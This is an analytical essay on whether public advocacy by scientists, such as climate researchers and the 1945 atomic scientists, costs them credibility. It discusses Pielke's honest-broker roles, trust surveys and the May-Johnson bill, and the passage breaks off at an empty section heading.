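# Scientists as Advocates and the Credibility Costs of Sounding Alarms

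## What counts as advocacy, and why scientists fear it costs them credibility

Scientists who study a hazard are often among the first to see how serious it is. Some only publish their results. Others also warn the public or press governments to act, as physicists did with nuclear weapons after 1945 and as climate scientists have done with greenhouse gases. Their critics, many of them fellow scientists, argue that the public listens to scientists because they seem to take no side, and that a scientist who takes one loses that advantage.

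Scientists have argued about advocacy for more than a century. *On Advocacy by Environmental Scientists* (Nelson and Vucetich, 2009), a review of the arguments by a philosopher and an ecologist, opens with the zoologist William Temple Hornaday's 1914 complaint that 90 percent of American zoologists stuck to their desks and did nothing to defend wildlife. It also cites a letter to *Science* whose writer took the other view, that an ecologist who makes apocalyptic statements sacrifices credibility for passion.

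### Advocacy, activism and Donner's continuum

Advocacy means publicly recommending or supporting a policy or course of action, usually through conventional channels such as articles, testimony or open letters. Activism means direct public action for a cause, such as marches and campaigns. It can extend to civil disobedience, which is deliberate, public and non-violent law-breaking meant to change policy.

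Writers define advocacy differently. Nelson and Vucetich count even assessing a policy as advocacy, because an assessment usually helps or hurts the policy, whether or not the assessor notices. By that definition, nearly every scientist who advises a government is an advocate, and the question of whether to advocate largely disappears. In *Advocacy*, Messling, Lu and van Eck (2025) define it more narrowly as a plea in support of something, made with the intent to persuade others to believe and act similarly.

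In *The IPCC and finding the balance between science and advocacy*, Simon Donner, a climate scientist at the University of British Columbia, places science and advocacy on a continuum rather than drawing a line between them. At the science end, judgements are mostly objective. As a scientist moves towards advocacy, personal worldview influences the judgements more, and they become more uncertain because each step draws on further models or decision rules. The professional risk also grows. His example comes from the Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change (IPCC), the United Nations body that assesses climate research. The panel wrote that human influence on the climate is clear, and that calling this influence "dangerous" takes value judgements as well as risk assessment. A scientist who says that governments should cut emissions has moved further towards advocacy, and one who demands a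 particular carbon tax has moved further still.

The continuum sorts judgements by their content, so activism doesn't quite fit. Most activism belongs near the advocacy end because marchers usually demand something, but a scientist can make the same demand in a journal or while blocking a road, and an audience may react very differently to the two. Donner's claim about professional risk also assumes much of what is in dispute. He attributes the risk to the norms of science and to the public's view of science as objective. *Scientific advocacy*, a later article by Schmidt and Donner (2017), ties the risk to whether the audience shares the values behind the scientist's position. On this second account, unlike the first, a scientist who recommends something popular might face very little risk.

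### Credibility and its parts

Credibility is how much an audience sees a speaker as competent, honest and well-meaning. Researchers usually measure these qualities separately. For example, van Sebille, Weel and colleagues (2026), in *The effect of advocacy on perceived credibility of climate scientists*, asked readers to rate a scientist on nine statements, three each for competence (or expertise), integrity and goodwill (or benevolence). Separate ratings matter because a plea for action could make a scientist seem more caring but less honest, and an average would hide both changes.

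People can trust one scientist and doubt the field, or doubt a field and still trust science as a whole, so it also matters whose credibility is at stake. *Gaps in public trust between scientists and climate scientists* (2025), a comparison across 68 countries, found slightly lower trust in climate scientists than in scientists in general. *How social evaluations shape trust in 45 types of scientists* criticizes treating all scientific occupations as the same. When one scientist's conduct changes trust in a field, or in scientists generally, the effect is called a spillover.

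### The argument in five premises

The claim that advocacy costs scientists their credibility, and that they should therefore hold back, needs five premises:

- **P1.** Scientists' influence depends on their credibility.
- **P2.** Their credibility depends on seeming impartial.
- **P3.** Advocacy removes that appearance.
- **P4.** The loss spreads from the advocate to the field.
- **P5.** The loss outweighs what the advocacy gains.

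P1 to P3 imply harm only to the scientist who advocates, who might reasonably accept it. P4 gives colleagues reason to complain, because they are trusted less over a statement they never made. P5 treats the loss of trust as a reason for restraint. It is the hardest of the five to test, because it requires comparing that loss with a policy gain that may take decades to appear.

P2 is less obvious than it looks. Impartiality is not usually counted as a part of credibility, so losing it can harm credibility only by damaging one of the usual parts. The most plausible is integrity, because the audience begins to suspect that the scientist has bent the findings to suit the cause. Patients do not generally think less of a doctor who wants them to recover. Nelson and Vucetich make a similar comparison, arguing that a doctor should be impartial about a drug company's fortunes but not about the patient's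 health.

### What climate scientists say they fear

To find out why scientists worry, Messling and colleagues interviewed 47 climate experts, 27 in the United States and 20 in the United Kingdom, between April and August 2018. The interviews averaged 70 minutes. Forty-one of the experts were natural scientists, and the other six worked mainly on communicating climate science. The researchers sorted what they heard into four concerns, two against advocacy and two in favour.

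One concern about advocacy was biased science. Interviewees feared that an advocate's results would look contrived to support a political opinion, and some thought that this suspicion alone could derail a career. The other concern was abuse of authority. A layperson cannot easily tell where a scientist's expertise ends, so a climate modeller who gives opinions on tax policy benefits from trust earned in climate science. Several interviewees doubted that saying they spoke as citizens would solve this problem, because audiences still saw them as scientists.

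Interviewees also gave reasons for advocacy, including a duty to warn and the need to defend science against people who misuse it. One compared a silent climate scientist to a doctor who does not tell a patient about a cancer. Others pointed out that the public had paid for their research. The same person often held several of these concerns, so they do not divide scientists into two camps.

The interviews only partly fit the five premises. Some scientists did fear that others would tar them "with the same brush" if a colleague spoke out, which is P4 from the point of view of the scientists affected. But when interviewees talked about suspicions of bias, they most feared losing the trust of other scientists, who review their papers and judge their independence. One recalled a senior researcher publicly attacking him and his colleagues for seeking fame. Many of the younger interviewees wanted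 to do more advocacy but worried about the risks, especially to their careers, and some were willing to wait until they had built a reputation for sound science. P1 to P5 concern the public, but a young scientist could have good reason to keep quiet even if the public didn't mind advocacy at all.

Messling and colleagues chose participants for their expertise and then recruited others whom those participants recommended, so the study shows the range of fears but not how common each one is. It also records what scientists expect to happen to them, which is weaker evidence than what does happen.

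### The case for speaking

Opponents of restraint such as Nelson and Vucetich argue that a scientist who abstains from advocacy lends support to whichever policy the most powerful people already back. They cite the chemist Sherwood Rowland, who campaigned against chlorofluorocarbons before he knew for certain what ozone loss would do, because he thought the possible consequences were too severe for him to do nothing. Their broader argument is that good citizens have a duty to take part in policy debates as well as they can, that scientists are citizens, and that the duties of research seldom override that duty.

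This seems right about the effects of silence, but it is a weaker reply to P2 and P3. Those premises concern appearances, and an audience may well see a silent scientist as impartial regardless of what the silence causes. Some people do not see silence that way. One scientist in the 2018 interviews had heard that staying quiet made him an advocate for the other side. Messling and colleagues call for experiments on whether people interpret silence as agreement.

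The other objection holds that values enter science anyway, so scientists have no impartial position to lose. Gavin Schmidt, a climate scientist at NASA, argues in *What should climate scientists advocate for?* (2015) that any public statement in a politicised field is advocacy for something, and that scientists should openly state the mix of values and science behind their views. In *Finding the balance between science and values in public engagement* (2014), Donner responds to Roger Pielke's idea of the "honest broker", an expert who sets out all the options and leaves the decision to others. Donner points out that nobody can fit all the relevant research into a 700-word newspaper article, so even presenting facts involves choosing which ones to include.

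Philosophers have a more precise version, the argument from inductive risk. Evidence never proves a hypothesis outright, so anyone who accepts one risks being wrong. How much evidence is enough depends on how bad the mistake would be, and that is an ethical question. In *The Scientist qua Scientist Makes Value Judgments*, Richard Rudner (1953) compared the claim that a drug does not contain a lethal quantity of a toxic ingredient with the claim that a batch of belt buckles is not defective. A scientist should demand far stronger evidence for the claim about the drug.

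If releasing a poisonous drug would be 99 times as bad as holding back a safe one, releasing a drug makes sense only when the probability that it is safe exceeds 99 percent. If the two mistakes were equally bad, any probability above 50 percent would be enough. Scientists can estimate this probability from laboratory data, but they cannot use those data to determine how much worse one mistake is than the other.

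On this view, values affect only how much evidence scientists should demand. As Elliott (2011) explains, Rudner and his predecessor C. West Churchman agreed that scientists must not accept a hypothesis merely because it suits their politics. Earlier philosophers had tried to keep values out of even the decision about how much evidence to require. They let values influence how scientists come up with ideas, but wanted those ideas tested by reason and evidence alone. Heather Douglas, in *Rejecting the Ideal of Value-Free Science*, begins her case against that ideal by recalling that this separation never fully held.

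A well-known reply to Rudner's argument is that scientists could decline to accept or reject hypotheses, report a 97 percent probability that the drug is safe, and let a regulator decide. In *The scientist qua policy advisor makes value judgments*, Katie Steele concedes that critics were right to fault Rudner's argument as it stood. But she maintains that his conclusion holds for scientists who advise governments, because putting results into a form that policymakers can use requires its own value judgements.

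Even if Steele is right, the argument does not justify policy advocacy. It shows that a scientist who calls a drug safe has weighed the harms of error, not that the same scientist should campaign for a ban. Nelson and Vucetich, who favour advocacy, also reject that inference. They say that calling science a kind of advocacy because both involve values is like concluding that bats lay eggs because birds do and both can fly. And P2 requires only that scientists *seem* impartial, which they could do even if every philosopher agreed that they never are.

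Nelson and Vucetich also dispute the premises about credibility. They name the biologists E. O. Wilson, Stuart Pimm and Jane Lubchenco as advocates whose scientific standing did not suffer. The chemist Linus Pauling did lose standing when he promoted vitamin C as a cure-all, but they attribute this to the claim rather than the advocacy. These cases show that the damage is avoidable, but they are weak evidence that it is unlikely, since eminent scientists who kept their standing are a poor sample of everyone who advocated. Nelson and Vucetich respond that only scientists can judge scientific credibility, and that they almost always grant it to honest work. This is hard to reconcile with the fears that the 2018 interviewees reported. It also mostly fails to address P1, because influence over policy depends partly on people who are not scientists. For public opinion, Nelson and Vucetich rely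 on surveys, and much larger ones now exist.

### How much the public trusts scientists, and what it wants from them

Cologna, Mede and colleagues (2025), in *Trust in scientists and their role in society across 68 countries*, gave the same questionnaire to 71,922 people between November 2022 and August 2023. Twelve questions measured trust in scientists on a scale from 1 (very low) to 5 (very high). The average was 3.62, and no country's average was low. Openness to other views, one of the four parts of trustworthiness the researchers measured, scored lowest.

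| Part of trustworthiness | Average (1 to 5) | Share giving a favourable answer to one of the questions |
|---|---|---|
| Competence | 4.02 | 78% think scientists qualified |
| Integrity | 3.58 | 57% think most scientists honest |
| Benevolence | 3.55 | 56% think most scientists care about people's well-being |
| Openness | 3.33 | 42% think scientists pay attention to others' views |

These numbers are somewhat reassuring. Most of those who did not call scientists honest chose the midpoint of the scale, and only 11 percent called them dishonest. But "moderately high" trust is weaker than enthusiasm, and it could still fall. *How social evaluations shape trust in 45 types of scientists* cites a 2018 worldwide figure of only 18 percent with high trust in scientists.

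The survey also asked what scientists ought to do. In *Survey Says … Most People Trust Scientists*, their summary of the results, Marques, Mede and colleagues (2025) report that 83 percent of people want scientists to communicate with the public, 52 percent want them more involved in policymaking and 49 percent want them to advocate specific policies. Cologna and colleagues report that 21 percent disagree on policymaking and 23 percent on advocacy. Supporters of advocacy therefore outnumber opponents by about two to one but fall just short of a majority, and more than a quarter of people take neither side. The figures vary a good deal by country; in Australia, for example, 66 percent favour advocacy.

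This counts against a strong form of P3, in which the public sees any policy recommendation as a breach of the scientist's role, but it doesn't show much more. The question named no policy, and people who support advocacy by scientists in general may support it less when a scientist opposes something they want. People who trust scientists more also tend to favor their involvement in policy more, so much of the approval comes from the audience a scientist is least likely to lose.

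To learn whether advocacy itself changes trust, researchers mostly use vignette experiments. They randomly assign people to groups that read slightly different descriptions, such as one of a scientist who reports a finding and one of a scientist who also makes a recommendation, and then ask them to rate what they read. Because assignment is random, any difference between the groups must come from the change in wording or from chance. Researchers often express that difference as an effect size, *d*, which is the gap between two averages divided by the standard deviation (a measure of how widely individual answers spread). By convention, 0.2 is small, 0.5 medium and 0.8 large. On the 68-country trust scale, where the standard deviation was 0.70, a small effect would move the average by 0.14 of a point.

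## Pielke's honest broker and the other roles a scientist can take

In *The Honest Broker* (2007), Roger Pielke Jr., then a political scientist at the University of Colorado, argued instead that scientists can press for policies without harming science as long as they do it openly. In his view, the harm comes from scientists who press for a policy while claiming only to report the facts. If he is right, P3 holds for fewer scientists than critics of advocacy suppose, and those scientists should be open about their advocacy rather than give it up.

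### Two questions and four roles

Pielke bases his roles on two questions, as a critical review of his book in American Scientist (2008) explains. One is how democracy works. In the view Pielke names after James Madison, interest groups compete and their competition produces policy, so an expert who enters politics does so on some group's side. In the view he names after the political scientist E. E. Schattschneider, citizens cannot design policies themselves but can choose among them if experts and leaders make the alternatives clear.

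The other question is how science serves policy. In the linear model, scientists establish the facts first, and agreement on the facts then leads to agreement on what to do. In the stakeholder model, the people who will use the knowledge help to shape the research, and nobody pretends that the science is free of values. Two answers to each question give four roles:

| | Linear model of science | Stakeholder model of science |
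|---|---|---|
| Madison: groups compete | Pure scientist | Issue advocate |
| Schattschneider: experts clarify the choice | Science arbiter | Honest broker |

A pure scientist publishes results and leaves competing groups to use them as they can. A science arbiter also keeps to the facts but answers decision-makers' factual questions. An issue advocate tries to narrow the choice, often to a single option. An honest broker tries to clarify or widen the choice and leaves the decision to someone else.

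Pielke calls these ideal types, which real people only approximate. In a later online introduction to the scheme, he doubts that the pure scientist exists, since whoever pays for research expects it to be useful. He thinks a healthy system needs people in all four roles, but complains that there are plenty of advocates and few honest brokers.

In *Four idealized roles of science in policy and politics*, the first chapter of his book, Pielke illustrates the roles with a visitor who asks a local where to have dinner. The pure scientist hands over the US government's *Dietary Guidelines for Americans*. The science arbiter, like a hotel concierge, answers whatever the visitor asks, such as which restaurants serve lobster on the water. The issue advocate steers the visitor to one restaurant. The honest broker supplies information on every restaurant in town. When Pielke told the story in a talk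 covered by The Working Waterfront, his advocate recommended McDonald's, and Pielke wondered aloud whether the man owned stock in the company or had a nephew who worked there, which is the kind of suspicion that P3 describes.

Suppose a legislature wants to reduce carbon emissions. The pure scientist publishes an estimate of how much warming a tonne of carbon dioxide causes and takes no further part. The science arbiter waits for a question, such as how far emissions would fall under a tax of a given size, and answers it. The issue advocate campaigns for the tax, as the climate scientist James Hansen has done. In *What Role for Experts in the Climate Debate?*, Alvarez suggests that an honest broker could write a report covering the tax, solar and wind power, government support for innovation, measures to make places more resilient, nuclear power, and carbon capture and storage, and leave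 the choice to the legislators.

### Tornado politics and abortion politics

The suitable role depends on the dispute. Pielke asks readers to imagine fifty people in an auditorium who hear that a tornado is coming and have to decide whether to shelter in the basement. They all want to live, so they need information about when and where the tornado will hit and how strong it will be. He then asks readers to imagine the same fifty people deciding whether their community should permit abortion. More research will not lead them to agree, because they disagree about values.

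A dispute is "tornado politics" only if people share the relevant values and uncertainty is low. A science arbiter, or perhaps even a pure scientist, is then enough, because everyone who knows the facts will make the same choice. If either condition fails, the dispute is "abortion politics". People can then know the facts and still disagree about what to do, so a scientist who engages with the decision must either argue for one option, as an issue advocate, or lay out several, as an honest broker.

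Scientists who sound an alarm usually think their warning is like a tornado warning, and to an audience that agrees, "get to the basement" hardly sounds like advocacy. Climate change is harder to classify because scientists can measure the hazard, but people disagree about how much to spend on preventing it and who should pay. Pielke thinks most of the fight over climate policy is about such questions, and that trouble starts when scientists treat this kind of dispute, which he calls abortion politics, as if it were tornado politics.

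The reviewer for American Scientist objects that the boundary moves. Burning a lot of carbon was once seen as a lifestyle choice, but new knowledge has led many people to think it wrong. Technology can also move the boundary, for example if reprogramming ordinary cells makes it unnecessary to destroy embryos. The carbon example is more damaging to Pielke. People could change their minds about emissions without changing their values, because they already thought it was bad to hurt people and only had to learn that emissions do so. A scientist who supplies such knowledge may be useful in a dispute that looked like abortion politics at the start. Pielke could reply that the climate dispute has continued for decades after scientists established the harm.

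### Stealth issue advocacy

Pielke describes a fifth role that he recommends to nobody, the stealth issue advocate, who argues for a policy while posing as a pure scientist or a science arbiter. Open advocates, by contrast, have "a noble role in any democracy", he writes in the book's last chapter, *Making sense of science in policy and politics* (Pielke, 2007).

Pielke gave an example to the economist Matt Burgess in the Free Mind Podcast's *Roger Pielke Jr. Podcast Transcript* (2023). People often say that according to the IPCC, the world has to cut emissions by 50 percent by 2030, without adding that the cut is necessary only if the world wants a certain chance of keeping warming to 1.5°C, a target governments chose by negotiation. Burgess then suggested a more open version, in which a scientist says that without the cut the world will probably miss the target, explains why this is worrying,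 and concludes that we should stop using oil. Pielke called that "perfectly fine". Both versions support the same policy, but the second lets listeners see where the science ends and reject the value judgement without rejecting the science.

Without that opening, opponents of the policy have to attack the science. *Devaluing Science* (Adler, 2007), a law professor's mostly favourable review, reports Pielke's view that many opponents of the Kyoto Protocol, the 1997 climate treaty, talked about uncertain forecasts when their real objection was the cost. Supporters became afraid to admit gaps in the science. Both sides were then arguing about values in the language of science. As in P4, but with concealment rather than advocacy as the cause, Pielke fears that if the public comes to see findings as extensions of scientists' politics, science will have less and less influence on policy.

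Pielke's main case is the reception of *The Skeptical Environmentalist* (2001), in which the Danish statistician Bjørn Lomborg argued that the environment was in better condition than environmentalists claimed. *Scientific American* ran a set of hostile responses under a headline about science defending itself. Pielke remarked that a headline about "our political perspective" defending itself would have been more accurate but would have carried far less authority.

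He also compares climate policy with the intelligence on Iraq before the 2003 invasion. The Bush administration wanted certainty to justify a pre-emptive war, intelligence became a form of advocacy, and the agencies lost credibility. The comparison supports his argument less than it seems to, because the agencies were wrong about the weapons and would have lost credibility for that even if they had never favoured a war. We can't infer from it whether a stealth advocate whose facts are right would lose credibility too.

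Adler thinks Pielke blames scientists too much for what legislators have done. Under the US Clean Air Act, the Environmental Protection Agency must regulate any pollutant it finds to endanger health, even if regulation is a poor way to deal with the problem. In the 1970s the agency had to spend resources on lead from smelters and factories, although cars were known to be the greater threat. Such a law gives both supporters and opponents of regulation a reason to fight over the finding. A scientist on the agency's panel also cannot be a mere arbiter, because answering the factual question decides the policy.

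In the same Free Mind Podcast interview, Pielke said that "combatant academics", who are loudly partisan in public, also give people a reason for distrust, because listeners with other politics wonder why they should believe someone who doesn't share their values. He compared such academics to a doctor who opens the appointment by announcing how much he loves a certain drug. This claim fits his theory less neatly, because combatant academics hide nothing. If Pielke is right about them, scientists who are open about their politics avoid the charge of deceit, but P3 is still true for the part of the audience that disagrees with them.

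### The charge against RealClimate and the IPCC

RealClimate is a blog that working climate scientists started in December 2004 to give journalists and the public the scientific context of news stories. One of them, Michael Mann, told the magazine *Mother Jones* that it was a resource for people looking for an honest broker. Pielke (2005) objected in *More on Real Climate as Honest Broker*, a post on his blog Prometheus. He granted that Mann mostly kept to the science. But the magazine had presented climate politics as a battle between environmentalists and skeptics, fought over the science, and he argued that "sticking to the science" in that setting meant taking a side. Mann could not avoid contributing to issue advocacy or being useful to it.

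Pielke published part of a reply from a prominent climate scientist he did not name. The scientist said that he and his colleagues could discuss water vapour or ice cores without bringing in policy, and that Pielke's theory implied they either did not understand their own motives or were hiding them. He wrote that conversations tend not to go well with someone who has decided in advance that you are "a fool or a knave". Pielke called this a fair response. He rejected only the suggestion that he had accused them of pseudo-science, because his point would stand even if their science was first-rate. He said that scientists who enter a political arena cannot hide behind the science and would do better to discuss policy options explicitly.

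The scientist had the stronger argument in this exchange. Pielke defines a stealth advocate as someone who tries to conceal their advocacy, but his evidence against Mann was about the effect of Mann's words in a debate that other people had framed. If that effect is enough to make someone a stealth advocate, nobody can be a science arbiter on a contested subject, which is where a legislature most needs one. His evidence does support the weaker claim that a blog that mainly answers one side's errors should not call itself an honest broker. RealClimate was trying to be a science arbiter by Pielke's definitions.

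Pielke also accused the IPCC of stealth issue advocacy, for building assumptions that favour certain policies into what it presented as pure science. The panel's own standard is that its reports should be "policy-relevant but not policy-prescriptive". Susan Solomon, who co-chaired its 2007 report on the physical science, followed that standard strictly. Alvarez relates that she declined to say what should be done about the findings, because she thought society had to choose and science was only one input. Her restraint is a defence against the charge of campaigning, but not against Pielke's charge, which concerns assumptions inside the analysis.

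Some of Pielke's opponents agree with him about those assumptions. Malik, Ford and Hamidi (2026), in *A critique of climate objectivity in the context of global injustice*, argue that emission scenarios shape policy as well as describing possible futures, and that supposedly neutral economic models contain a built-in commitment to continued growth. Pielke, who has his own objections to the most extreme scenarios, wants such bodies to widen the options, while Malik and colleagues want them to be open about their values and to serve justice. Pielke has also praised some of the panel's work, saying in 2023 that it had done a very good job on extreme weather.

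### Can anyone be an honest broker?

Smith (2008), in *Can Science Policy Advice Be Disinterested?*, calls the honest broker "a unicorn", an individual without interests, agenda or values, never sighted in Washington. Pielke mostly agrees about individuals, since everyone has biases and hardly anyone knows everything relevant to a policy. He therefore assigns both brokering and arbitration to committees, ideally authoritative ones with good connections to policymakers. But Smith points out that the IPCC is already a broad committee of experts, and Pielke accuses it of stealth advocacy. Pielke has also complained that leading advisory bodies let themselves be drawn into advocacy. A committee may reduce the influence of one member's bias, but it can't do much about a bias that most members share.

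Smith doubts that policymakers want a disinterested adviser. At a Washington conference in 2003, he asked the Republican and Democratic staff directors of a congressional science and technology committee whom they turned to most for scientific advice. Both named their favourite lobbyist. They said lobbyists have to be accurate or their reputations will be ruined. Two staff directors are a tiny sample, and they can punish a lobbyist who misleads them in a way the public cannot punish a scientist. Still, their answer counts against P2, because they trusted someone they knew to be partial.

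Pielke compares the honest broker to a travel website, which tells you where you could go and not where you should. But even a travel website has to list some hotel first, and the choice of options can also favour one side. On climate, adding nuclear power or carbon capture to the list helps the people who favour them and may weaken the push for a carbon tax. When a reader asked whether Prometheus was an honest broker or an issue advocate, Pielke answered that it was clearly an advocate on several subjects, including the need for climate policy to consider more options. He added that the two roles differ by degree, though nobody can play both at once. He thereby conceded that widening the choice can itself be a form of advocacy. Pielke also has a stake in the climate dispute, since he researches disaster losses and has for years accused other scientists and journalists of overstating the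 link between extreme weather and warming. That doesn't refute his typology, but readers can reasonably apply the typology to him.

The scheme also appears to need a clean separation of facts from values, which Pielke does not claim exists. He says it may be possible in a weather forecast, but that in climate change and COVID-19 the two are "all mixed up together", and he rejects the advice that a scientist should wear one hat for facts and another for values. This makes it harder to say what a stealth advocate has hidden. A comment by the climate modeller Tim Palmer under Gavin Schmidt's RealClimate post *Science is not value free* (2024) suggests a solution. Palmer regards the statement that we must cut emissions *to reduce the risk* of extreme weather as objective. Without that purpose, the statement contains a value judgement on which climate scientists have no special expertise. The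 longer statement isn't wholly value-free either, because someone must decide how much evidence it needs, a problem known as inductive risk. But an audience can at least check whether the purpose is stated, which is all that Pielke's charge of stealth requires.

The American Scientist reviewer sees values at a deeper level, in what scientists choose to study and how they collect and classify information. A speaker can state every condition without revealing those choices. The reviewer therefore wants advisers to be honest brokers of *scientific* alternatives, who disclose the limits and uncertainty of their knowledge.

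Finally, one option may be plainly worse than the rest. A list of restaurants serves a visitor badly if it includes, without comment, one that poisoned its customers last week. Pielke's definition lets the broker add the comment, since clarifying a choice includes explaining its consequences. But it gives no rule for when to remove the restaurant, which would narrow the choice. The American Scientist reviewer argues that the public sometimes needs a narrower choice. In Britain, the Warnock Commission's 1984 report proposed allowing regulated experiments on embryos for up to 14 days and banning them after that. The limit was politically acceptable, and the reviewer credits it with calming a conflict over values that more options would probably have prolonged. In Pielke's terms the commission was an open issue advocate, so he need not object to it. But the case counts against his view that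 deadlocked disputes lack brokers more than anything else.

### The exchange over Büntgen's article

In 2024 Ulf Büntgen, a professor of geography at Cambridge, published a short article in the journal *npj Climate Action* calling for climate science to be kept separate from climate activism. He worried about climate scientists who become activists, because he thought scholars should have no prior interest in the outcome of their studies, and about activists who pretend to be scientists. According to Varsity, a Cambridge student newspaper, he feared that the credibility of the whole field could suffer. He also accused scholars of using information selectively and of blaming too much on human-caused warming. Yet he said that he had "no problem with scholars taking public positions on climate issues". So his complaint is mainly about biased research, which his critics don't defend.

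They attacked the premise about prior interests. Schmidt asked whether a doctor working on a vaccine is supposed not to want it to work. He agreed that scientists should beware of confirmation bias, but thought it bizarre to require them not to care about the answer. He argued that if having values disqualified a scientist, opponents could dismiss anything any scientist recommended, so he repeated his earlier advice that scientists be open about their values. He aimed this argument at critics of "stealth advocacy" as well as at Büntgen, although Pielke gives scientists nearly the same advice.

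Van Eck, Messling and Hayhoe (2024), in *Challenging the neutrality myth in climate science and activism*, went further, denying that activism inherently biases research and calling value-free science both unattainable and undesirable. Two of them also worked on the interview study by Messling and colleagues that recorded scientists' fears about advocacy. Another reply, *The activism responsibility of climate scientists and the value of science-based activism* (2025), made the simpler objection that Büntgen had defined neither "science" nor "activism". The definition of activism matters because a scientist who marches with a placard advocates openly rather than by stealth, and so on Pielke's theory should worry us less than a panel member who slips a preference into a technical report.

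Palmer dissented in the comments on Schmidt's post. He thought scientists should strive for value-free research and could achieve it, and he said that some climate modellers play down the flaws in their models, perhaps because they fear weakening the political effect of the results. He had also found that undecided people listen better when he keeps his own values out of the explanation, because otherwise they can dismiss it as what someone with his values would say. This is an example of P3 from one experienced speaker. His account of the modellers' motives is a guess, but if he is right, their bias comes from wanting to persuade, which is closer to what Büntgen feared than Schmidt's example of the vaccine doctor is.

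Malik and colleagues criticised Büntgen and Pielke together, as defenders of a neutrality that protects existing power. That is a poor description of Pielke, who praises open advocacy and doesn't believe in value-free science. Malik and colleagues also claimed that the data do not support the idea that advocacy undermines credibility, and that scientists who are open about their values can gain trust. They cited other people's work for this and reported no measurements of their own.

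## The atomic scientists' campaign, 1945 to 1954

Many of the scientists who built the first atomic bombs later campaigned openly for laws and treaties, which makes them issue advocates in Pielke's terms. By November 1945, three months after Hiroshima was destroyed, they had an office in Washington and were explaining to senators why the army should not control atomic research. Garisto (2021), in *December 1945*, cites the historian Donald Strickland, who regarded this as the first major clash between scientists and politicians in the United States. The campaigners started with enormous prestige. They won a fight over a domestic law but lost a much larger one over international control of the bomb, and several of them were later suspected of disloyalty.

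### Warnings before Hiroshima

The first warnings were secret. James Franck, a physicist who had fled Germany, chaired a committee of seven at the Metallurgical Laboratory in Chicago, part of the wartime Manhattan Project that built the atomic bomb. In *The Franck Report* (Franck, Hughes and colleagues, 1945), the committee disclaimed any authority on national or international policy. Its members felt obliged to speak because they were among the few who knew of a grave danger "of which the rest of mankind is unaware".

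The Franck Report argued that the United States could not stay safe by keeping the bomb secret, because British, French, German and Soviet physicists already knew the basic facts. It also could not monopolize the world's uranium, since a country as large as the Soviet Union almost certainly had some. A bigger stockpile would not stop an enemy from destroying American cities in a surprise attack. The report concluded that safety required an international agreement based on trust, which the United States would forfeit by dropping the bomb on Japan without warning. It therefore proposed demonstrating the bomb first, in a desert or on a barren island, to representatives of the United Nations.

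This advice depended on a stated goal. Franck and colleagues wrote that if the government thought an agreement unlikely, it might do better to postpone even a demonstration, because other countries would start building bombs in earnest once they knew that one worked. Pielke approves of this kind of open advice.

Several of the committee's predictions were good. It thought other nations might need three or four years to overcome the American lead, and the Soviet Union tested its first bomb in August 1949, four years after Hiroshima. It expected an arms race to begin by the morning after the first demonstration of the bomb. According to *Not just Oppenheimer* (von Hippel, 2024), Stalin had started a bomb programme in 1943 but made it an urgent priority only after Hiroshima. The committee underestimated how powerful bombs would become, expecting that within ten years a single bomb could destroy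 five or ten square miles of a city. By 1954 the United States had tested a 15-megaton hydrogen bomb, about a thousand times as powerful as the Hiroshima bomb.

The committee did worse at predicting American opinion. It was certain that people who understood the bomb would support every attempt to make its use impossible. In a Gallup poll of 10 to 15 August 1945, 85 percent approved of using the bomb on Japanese cities and 10 percent disapproved. Yet in an October poll cited in the National WWII Museum's *Should Atomic Bombs Never Be Used as a Weapon?*, nearly 70 percent thought nobody should ever use atomic weapons again. Most people apparently approved of the two bombings but opposed any further use of atomic weapons.

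The report had little effect on the decision. *Physicists and the 1945 Decision to Drop the Bomb* (Byers, 2002) recounts that Arthur Compton, who directed the Chicago laboratory, forwarded the report with a covering memo, which Byers reads as an attempt to weaken its effect. Four days later, a panel of scientific advisers that included Compton, J. Robert Oppenheimer, Enrico Fermi and Ernest Lawrence told the government that it saw "no acceptable alternative to direct military use". Historians whom Byers cites think President Truman had already decided on 1 June, ten days before the date on the report. If so, the report's failure doesn't show that the committee lacked credibility.

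Leo Szilard, a physicist on Franck's committee, then wrote *A Petition to the President of the United States* (Szilard, 1945), which asked Truman not to use the bomb unless Japan had learned the detailed terms of peace and refused to surrender. Szilard and 69 others signed it. In the cover letter to an earlier and stronger version, he reminded colleagues that people condemned ordinary Germans for not protesting against the Nazis, and argued that scientists who stayed silent would have less excuse. Byers quotes his hope that many of them would go "clearly and unmistakably on record" against using the bomb. The petition put the signers' views on record, but according to the museum that reproduces the *Szilard Petition*, neither Truman nor the Secretary of War saw it before Hiroshima.

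Mitchell reports in *The First Nuclear Protest* that the FBI was already following Szilard, and that General Leslie Groves, the military head of the Manhattan Project, wrote to Churchill's science adviser on 4 July to ask how to combat Szilard and his colleagues. Gene Dannen, who transcribed Szilard's petition from the National Archives, describes two later lists in the same file that sort the signers into "Important" and "Not Important" and record when many of them left the project. He infers that officials used the lists to retaliate, which is plausible but not proven. The surveillance began while the bomb was still secret, so public advocacy can't have caused it.

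### The May-Johnson bill

After Hiroshima the War Department asked the scientists for restraint, and their new organisations stayed publicly quiet for two months. Then, on 3 October 1945, two members of Congress introduced the May-Johnson bill, which the War Department had drafted. It would have given a commission broad control over atomic research, let military officers run the commission, and punished breaches of secrecy with up to ten years in prison. Drueding (2004), in *The Natural Business of a Scientist*, does not think the bill was an open grab for military power, but she explains why younger scientists distrusted it. Many had resented military secrecy during the war, and they feared that other countries would take the bill as a sign that America was preparing to attack. They also had a personal stake, because the rules would govern their own work.

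In 1945, scientists from the main Manhattan Project sites founded the Federation of Atomic Scientists, later renamed the Federation of American Scientists. Only six of the 23 delegates in its Washington office that November were 35 or older. Its slogan was "No secret; no defense; world control!" Eugene Rabinowitch, who had drafted the Franck Report, became the founding editor of the movement's journal, the *Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists*, which began the same year.

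The scientists disagreed about the bill. Oppenheimer, Fermi and Lawrence signed a telegram urging Congress to pass it quickly. Herbert Anderson, a physicist at Los Alamos, where the bombs were designed, wrote that his confidence in these leaders was shaken and that he believed they had been duped. Oppenheimer then told a congressional committee that he did not know much about the bill, except that "you could do almost anything under" it. Compton shared some of the objections, but he wanted activists who discussed policy to make clear that they spoke as citizens. In private he complained that "our scientific boys" had confused the issue by lobbying congressmen. Drueding points out that Compton and the other advisers saw no contradiction in giving policy advice themselves.

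The young scientists won anyway. Truman withdrew his support for the bill by the end of November, and on 20 December Senator Brien McMahon, their main ally in Congress, introduced another that put civilians in charge. Congress tightened the new bill's secrecy provisions after a spy scandal in February 1946, but still passed it that summer as the Atomic Energy Act, which created a civilian Atomic Energy Commission.

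### The appeal to the public

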